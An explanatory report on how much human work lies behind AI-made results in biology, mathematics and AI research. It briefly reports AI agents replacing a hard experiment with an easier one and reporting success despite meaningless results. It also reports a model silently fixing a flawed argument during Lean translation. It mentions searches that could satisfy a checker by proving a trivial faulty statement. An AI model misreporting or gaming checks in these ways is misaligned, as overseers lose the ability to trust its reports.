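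The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Anthropic points out in its announcement that scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat, so spotting a pattern can lead to something important. But gene editing came only decades later, and most odd patterns probably lead to nothing comparable. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Feng Zhang of MIT, who helped develop CRISPR into a gene-editing tool, reviewed the results and called them an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery. Zhang added that such repeats deserve further study. His comments are compatible with Harrington's view, since one can value the lead and still reserve the word "discovery" for its explanation.

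O'Donnell (2026), in MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, says the difficulty lies in how AI companies describe their systems. The companies present these systems as discoverers, whereas scientists usually treat new knowledge as the product of many people and tools. Narrowing a huge list of candidates to a few is valuable either way.

A second objection came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, who said his team had already discovered the pattern. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that Mestre had worked on the system for four years. His team had often used Claude in that work, and he suspected that Anthropic had benefited from what the team told Claude. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre has stopped using Claude.

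These are separate accusations. If Mestre's team had found the pattern but not published it, Claude could still have found it independently, as Co-Scientist reached the Imperial team's explanation. The result would be less novel but just as informative about what the agents can do. If information from the chats had reached the model, the result would be much weaker evidence of independent ability, and some of the human work behind it would have gone uncredited.

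Session records show the agent examining the DNA directly, and Yoon and colleagues traced the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it more likely that the agent recognised the repeats from the sequence itself. Training could still have made the agent more likely to look where it did, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check.

### Laboratory skill

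None of these agents had to pipette a liquid or keep cells alive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on whether a language model can make up for a lack of laboratory practice. In this randomised trial of 153 novices, who averaged less than 5 out of 30 on a scale of laboratory experience, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of laboratory tasks. The trial does not show how much newer models would help or what models can do for trained biologists.

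Part of the difficulty is that experimental skill is often unwritten. Google DeepMind gives the example of getting a cell line to grow, which scientists learn through years of practice and failure. Laboratories have begun to write some of this knowledge into "skills", short instruction files that tell an agent how to carry out a task. These can pass on a protocol or a preferred method of analysis, but they are less useful for what an experimenter does by feel.

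Automated laboratories could take over some of this work, but cells would still need time to grow. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) also points out that each biological test gives only partial information. For now, AI companies are adding human experimenters alongside their agents. Google DeepMind has set up its own laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London and gives independent scientists both access to Co-Scientist and money to test the hypotheses.

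## Mathematics: AI proofs and machine checking

Of the fields described so far, mathematics is where the human work behind each new result has fallen most. A computer can check every step of a proof, sometimes overnight, while a biologist testing an agent's hypothesis still has to grow cells and wait. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most from a single prompt.

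Validation can be just as quick. An AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, on a Sunday afternoon in July 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the result by the next morning in London.

### How a model and a proof checker work together

An ordinary proof leaves out steps that experts can fill in. Lean, a programming language that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, requires the author to write out every definition and inference so that a computer can check them.

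One example is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number n is even if some whole number k satisfies n = k + k. If a = r + r and b = s + s, proving that a + b is even requires supplying a k and showing that a + b = k + k. If a language model proposes k = r × s, Lean cannot confirm the equation and returns an error message showing what remains to be proved. The model can then try k = r + s, for which the equation follows from the rules of addition.

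Research proofs use the same loop with far more steps. The model can fail thousands of times and still succeed, because each failure uses only computing time. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes such a system, which solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Checking a proof needs no laboratory, because a theorem is a claim about defined objects and the definitions and proof contain all the evidence. Anyone with the proof file can repeat the check. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to speed up science unevenly, with fields whose results computers can verify moving ahead of the rest.

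Translating a proof into Lean used to take people years. In 2024 Buzzard started a community project to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, produced a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

AI can also find faults in proofs that nobody has translated for machine checking. Torres reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

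### What people had already built

AI systems draw on a mathematical literature that people wrote over centuries. For example, on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. This limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Torres quotes another number theorist, Filippo Nuccio, as saying that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

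The second input is Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Mathematicians and programmers began it in 2017, and it has more than a million lines, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* describes such libraries as "painstakingly programmed". They let someone writing a new proof cite a standard theorem in one line instead of proving it again.

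Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long, and Mathlib is the only library it directly depends on, so Mathlib is a small part of the whole by line count. The result of the removal test is less obvious, because the proof would not run without Mathlib, but a model that can write 13 million lines in 11 days could probably write a replacement. People would then have to check the new library's definitions, because these determine what the theorem means.

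Problem lists are a smaller input, but they show why curation still matters when a computer does the checking. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of which Erdős problems are open. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its GPT-5 model had solved ten of them. Bloom looked into the details, and within days the claim proved false. *AI and Math State of the Art*, an online chronology, explains that GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. In August 2026 a newer OpenAI model produced a batch of Erdős proofs in Lean, which Bloom called "big news", according to the design company ZURB. Lean can verify that a proof is correct but not that it is new, and the A-Lab's claims also went wrong on novelty.

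Finally, someone has to state the problem itself in Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that did this for the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge's announcement.

### Proving the wrong statement

A small slip in the formal statement can make a hard problem trivial. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Here are a correct version and a faulty one:

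- Correct: for every number N, there is a number p such that p is greater than N, and p and p + 2 are both prime.
- Faulty: for every number N, there is a number p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime.

The faulty version is easy to prove by choosing p = 0. Zero is never greater than N, so the condition is never met and the statement is true regardless of any facts about primes. Lean would accept the proof because it correctly proves the faulty statement. A system that searches for anything Lean will accept is likely to find such a shortcut quickly.

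Real errors can be just as simple. González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6*, on a Lean discussion forum, that he had formalised a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Within five minutes, a reader pointed to a line labelled as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, so the theorem proved nothing about the zeros of the real function.

Buzzard had listed four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for the Riemann hypothesis in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how:

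- Does the formal statement match the problem? Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version.
- Does the code run? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- Does it prove that statement? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
- Could it exploit a fault in Lean? Lean's official checker and several others, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

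Huxiu reports that Claude had completed one of these checkers. That checker comes with its own formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the official and third-party checkers do not depend on it, which addresses the concern that the checking is circular. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. Most of the human judgement went into the first question, and people had done that work before the proof existed.

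A different problem arises when a machine-checked proof comes with a written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². When they asked for a Lean version, the model corrected the mistake without flagging it and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

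### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Forecasters and engineers use them routinely, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official problem has four versions. In versions A and B, the flow always stays smooth, while in C and D it can break down under a smooth outside force.

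On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. In the solution, a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it spins faster and faster, although its energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail who did what.

| Stage | What OpenAI's staff did | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Picked the open Millennium problems and a few others after hearing a rumour | |
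| Dividing the work | Gave versions A to D to separate groups of agents | Searched for proofs and disproofs |
| An easier problem | Asked about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity | Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours |
| Changing focus | Moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution | |
| Sharing ideas | Encouraged varied approaches and used a coding tool to pass insights between groups | About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start |
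| Checking | | GPT-6 Astra wrote and verified a Lean version in 17 hours |

In this account, the staff supplied none of the proof's steps, but they judged from the Euler result that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, and they passed insights to groups including the one that succeeded. Nobody has repeated the search without these decisions, so it is unclear how much the decisions contributed.

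The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion across all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work would have cost $6.5 million at the same rate. The agents used a more advanced internal model whose running costs OpenAI has not published, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI also puts the figure at several million dollars. A few days of staff time would cost far less, so computing made up almost all of the project's cost. Machine checking took 17 of the 105 hours, or 16%.

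These figures leave out the earlier mathematics. In a 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a new way to attack such problems, which he later extended with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They built solutions out of an infinite series of layers. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that the larger motions in the fluid amplify a small, fast ripple until it takes over, and the process repeats at a smaller scale. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made a version of the Euler equations break down in this way, but the outside force they used was too rough for the Clay problem, so the remaining step was to make it smooth.

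Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI relied heavily on this strategy. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Their work may have been essential, and it cost OpenAI almost nothing because their papers were public.

OpenAI also published a written proof, and Bastounis and colleagues found that it differs from the Lean version in several places. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. But Lean's guarantee covers the final theorem, so mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument still have to check it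 themselves.

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had spent about a year on the strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, with help from several companies' language models. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force (Scientific American). They had a machine-checked version a week later. They published on 7 September, earlier than planned and about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

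Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had tackled Navier–Stokes after learning that the pair were using a specific method on a related problem. The pair had used OpenAI's tools in their research, and Quanta reads a statement by Buckmaster as suggesting that the company's researchers or agents may have benefited from that work. Buckmaster did not claim to know whether they had.

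OpenAI confirms that it began its effort because of a rumour its researchers heard on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. In its announcement, it said it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

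OpenAI's other argument is that the proofs are very different. Its agents' Euler solution has no outside force, while the pair's result needs one. OpenAI also gave every version of the Navier–Stokes problem to some group of agents, so nobody had to know in advance that the versions with a force were promising. This is reasonable evidence against copying, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and two proofs can differ in detail even if one project learned from the other which direction to take.

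Even if OpenAI is right on every point, the rumour was a kind of human contribution, because it gave the company reason to think such problems were within reach and to spend millions of dollars on them. The rumour was also partly wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

They did so in November. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down with no outside force. The proof also has a Lean version, and it takes a different route from the layered one. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close by. Tao notes that experts already expected this approach to produce such a result. The pair and Matei Coiculescu also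 published a readable proof for the Euler equations without a force.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the main issue is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Mario Rodríguez Mestre stopped using Claude over a similar suspicion about the enzyme system. If many mathematicians did the same, they would lose some of AI's help.

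There is no agreement on how to give credit when a model does much of the work. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for people. Quanta reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

### Human guidance in other proofs

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed more human guidance than most of the 2026 results. Alpöge had been interested in the problem since his student days and worked on it with Claude for months. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge chose the problem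 and the general approach, and Claude supplied a key idea and the code.

An earlier attempt with less guidance had failed. In August Anthropic published a result about the zeta function that was a by-product of asking Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote up the result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague then worked out how it related to earlier research. Alpöge's guidance may explain the later success, but the model may also have improved in the meantime.

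An expert also took part in Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of objects in number theory called class groups. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer had checked the main theorems.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released machine-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem means that computing certain formulas takes an impractically large number of additions and multiplications. The question dates from the late 1970s, so neither company had to come up with it. The same-day announcements suggest that the result did not depend on one expert's guidance, unless one company had learned something from the other.

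Guidance therefore ranged from a single prompt to months of an expert's attention. The single-prompt results are the best evidence that the human share of the work can become very small, but Buzzard noted in mid-November that nobody had yet run the full set of checks on many of OpenAI's October proofs. The count of 377 also does not show how many of the results matter to other mathematicians.

### Understanding what the computer has verified

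Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to signal new understanding because whoever solved it almost certainly had a new idea, which other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster will damage this process. They also say rushed announcements leave no time to cite earlier work properly.

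Tao (2026) raised the same concern about Navier–Stokes a few days before the proof appeared. He pointed out that the problem was important for the methods people would develop to solve it, not for its practical uses, since engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work. An AI solution that nobody could learn from might spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

The Riemann proof shows how wide the gap between checking a proof and understanding it can be. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Reading it full-time at ten minutes a page would take about 20 years. Huxiu notes that the Clay Institute's prize requires formal publication, at least two years of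 public scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Even shorter proofs take longer to explain than to check. Buckmaster and Alpöge verified their September Euler proof within a week of finding it, then spent more than two weeks rewriting it and were still unhappy with the write-up. Thang Luong, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, expects a future of "proof indigestion", in which breakthroughs arrive faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide what to ask next.

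Others think the profession will adapt. Timothy Nguyen, another Google DeepMind researcher, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians already rely on proofs that no individual can fully absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages written over decades. Nguyen sees no problem if interpreting a machine's proof takes "a village of mathematicians".

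Some early evidence supports this view. Experts have already worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and one called its implications "staggering" (Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that by December Thorne, a number theorist, was lecturing on the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis to a packed theatre in Cambridge.

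Mathematicians' own habits may also contribute to the shortage of explainers. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that the profession rewards whoever proves a theorem first, although everyone knows that much of the hard work is making sense of existing results. Data curators have a similar complaint about how science gives credit.

Researchers can often use a theorem without first understanding its proof, which matters for the pace of research. In Lean, a later proof can cite a checked theorem in one line, however long the theorem's proof is. Mathematicians have spent decades proving results that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation. In 1976, the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the generalised hypothesis holds. Alpöge's proof covers the functions that the test depends on, so a programmer can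 now rely on that guarantee without reading any of the 17 million lines.

In OpenAI's project, staff gave the agents' Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes within days of its discovery, without a mathematician first having to turn it into a textbook chapter. Human understanding is therefore not necessarily a bottleneck for producing more theorems. It remains one for the medallists' goal, since they consider a result unfinished until someone understands it.

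## AI research: what people still do when models improve models

As in mathematics, people and agents do nearly all AI research on computers, and software can score many of the results. An agent that rewrites a training program can run it and see at once whether it is faster. But the field is closer to the laboratory sciences in its final test of a new idea, which is often a large training run that occupies expensive hardware for months. A small run can't always replace it, because a method that helps a small model may do little for a big one.

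The human share of the work matters especially in AI research because the product is a better AI system, which can then do more of the research. Researchers call this recursive improvement.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and developers track the loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

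### Who does each step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company divided this work between its staff and its Claude models in the first half of 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic from August to October and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. The table draws mainly on these two accounts.

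| Step | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | Suggests next steps and some experiments | Choose the problems and goals |
| Preparing data | Filters text, generates examples, grades answers | Decide what the model should learn, write tasks and grading rules |
| Writing code | Writes most of it | Set goals and review changes |
| Running experiments | Carries out well-specified experiments | Supply the measure of success and the computing budget |
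| Judging results | Analyses output and finds faults | Decide which results to trust and when to give up |
| Combining changes in a large training run | Helps with code and debugging | Lead the most important parts |

Coding has changed the most. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders put the figure above 90% if it includes scripts and experimental code. People supply the goal but often leave the method to Claude. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster but little information about the problem. Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

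People at Anthropic still review code, though Claude now reads every proposed change first. The company tested this automated reviewer on past changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

Anthropic says people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It tested part of this on 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos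 Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the test shows that the models improved but not that Claude has better judgement than researchers. The judge might also favour ideas like its own.

If choosing problems matters most in research, automating the rest may not achieve much. Anthropic replies that big ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. METR's findings suggest that this routine work was not yet fully automated either. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AI still could not make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training,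 although researchers had seen early signs that it soon might.

### Dividing progress between data, algorithms and scale

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much past progress came from each of better data, better algorithms and more computing power. They usually express an improvement as the computing it saves. If a new method needs 10 hours to reach the accuracy the old one reaches in 40 on the same hardware, its compute-equivalent gain is 4.

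An influential 2024 estimate held that language models became 22,000 times more efficient in their use of computing between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes produced this gain. They removed innovations one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, they gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

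Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training networks of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of accuracy to 29 at a higher one, and to 352 when extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget for a notable model. Another gain that depends on scale, a factor of 3.7, came from dividing computing differently between network size and data. Developers had been making networks larger without adding enough data until researchers showed in 2022 that the two should grow together. Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues counted added a factor of 2.6.

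These three factors multiply to about 3,400 (the unrounded total is 3,360). Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, and both need a lot of computing power to have their full effect.

The 2023 figures are long extrapolations, since the largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, according to *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, an online comment on the work. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, but they suggest that data selection could explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap between their total and 22,000. The commenter adds that their method might miss much of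 the benefit of better data, because they measured loss on ordinary training text, and better data may help more with useful tasks.

In an experiment from September 2026, researchers tested the effect of data directly by training small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. At the largest computing budget, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12, compared with 3.7 for replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one.

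The data improved without people reading more web pages. The 2019 dataset consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so it relied on millions of small human judgements. The 2025 dataset started from a far larger crawl of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. People still designed the filter and decided what counted as an improvement. An agent could do much of the remaining work by filtering the data in two ways, training a small model on each version and comparing the scores.

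The 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains can't simply be turned into shares of the total. Multiplied together they come to 44-fold, but changing both the data and the recipe gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The result may also exaggerate the importance of data for large models, because small models have less spare capacity and so benefit more from careful filtering. The questions favoured ordinary English web text, and a dataset rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions did badly on them. Many algorithmic advances are also meant to stop large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs.

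The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different dates. The data experiment starts in 2019, after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM in leading language models, so it leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Epoch AI considers both explanations plausible and suggests that much of what researchers had called algorithmic progress may come from better data and a few changes that work best at scale.

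Neither study covers reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### Tasks and grading rules

Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose answers a grader can score. A computer can grade a programming task by running tests. No program can check a legal memo that way, so developers hire experts to write tasks and rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. For example, a rubric for a contract memo might give four points for noticing that a clause is unenforceable and two for citing the right statute, and deduct three for inventing a court case. A second model can then apply the rubric to thousands of attempts.

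This is curation too, though the experts write the material instead of selecting it. Developers can reuse a task to train later models until the models solve it every time. It then no longer separates good attempts from bad ones, and someone has to write a harder task. This expert work therefore recurs, unlike building an archive, but not with every result.

Models can write some of the training tasks themselves. For example, an agent can insert a bug into working software and use the existing tests to score repairs. Developers can then remove tasks that the current model always or never solves. Large laboratories use a lot of model-generated data, but they publish too little to show what share of their training tasks people still write. Using model-written tasks is safest when a program checks the answers. If a model writes both a legal problem and its grading rubric, the same misunderstanding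 may appear in each.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of training data would slow AI progress but probably not stop it from accelerating. The paper addresses a common worry that training AI to do every job would take millions of recorded examples of people doing it, which could take years or decades to collect.

### Improving a program against a score

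Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, shows how much a system can do once people have written a good scoring rule. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve prompts Gemini models to propose changes to the program, scores each new version with the evaluator, and builds on the best ones. It can repeat this thousands of times without anyone reading the intermediate programs.

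Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so speeding it up further would bring little benefit.

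In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out that AlphaEvolve needs a human expert to define a clear measure of success in advance. Writing the evaluator may take little of the total effort, but without it the system cannot distinguish better programs from worse ones. The evaluator also has to measure what people want. If it rewards speed and does not check the answers, the fastest program may be one that skips the calculation.

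Newer models are much better at this type of work. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

Anthropic also gave agents a more open-ended problem, published in April 2026. They had to find out whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was the part of the gap that a method closed:

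gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% closes half the gap. Two researchers closed 23% of the actual gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 an hour. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents spent around ten times as long on the problem.

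The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

### Whole research projects

Most research questions do not come with a score. To test how far agents could take such questions, Trehan and Chopra built a pipeline of six agents to turn an idea into a machine-learning paper. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and ran the code. These are 2025 models, well behind those of late 2026.

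The project's agents generated research ideas from more than 135 published papers. People picked four of the ideas after asking the researchers who wrote those papers how good and feasible the ideas were. Only one of the four led to a finished paper.

In one failure, an agent had to combine two complicated methods for planning ahead. When training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, the agent treated the delay as an error and switched to a simpler method, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. In another, the plan was to use a fixed dataset, but the underlying system has to collect new data as it learns. The agents also continued a comparison when the established method was performing 95% below its published level, which made the results meaningless. They often reported success despite such problems.

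The successful project studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training, and found that a plausible way of detecting them fails. A human expert and three AI reviewers assessed the paper for Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this one.

On the conference's checklist, Trehan and Chopra credited AI with at least 95% of the experimental design, the execution and the writing. But people set the research areas, chose the ideas, stopped most of the failing experiments and toned down exaggerated claims. In the successful project, a person also had to point out meaningless output that the agents did not flag. People did a small proportion of the work, but their contribution was probably large by the removal test, since the paper might not have survived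 review without it.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes The AI Scientist, a better-known system from the company Sakana AI that also proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance before they withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept weaker papers than the main conferences do. People did some of the selection here too, according to Trehan and Chopra, who note that researchers picked three promising ideas from 40 that the system had generated.

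Some of these failures probably came from the limits of the models at the time. Trehan and Chopra noted that in November 2025 a leading model could complete tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 40 minutes, with a 50% success rate. By spring 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, although another Claude model judged what counted as success. Better persistence should make agents less likely to replace a hard experiment with an easy one, but it is less clear that it would help them recognise a meaningless comparison.

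### How much faster researchers work

The most careful measurements of AI's effect on speed come from controlled trials, but these are also the most out of date. METR asked experienced developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had believed it was saving them time.

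A larger trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but neither result clearly differs from zero. METR considers both figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed the work on which AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger.

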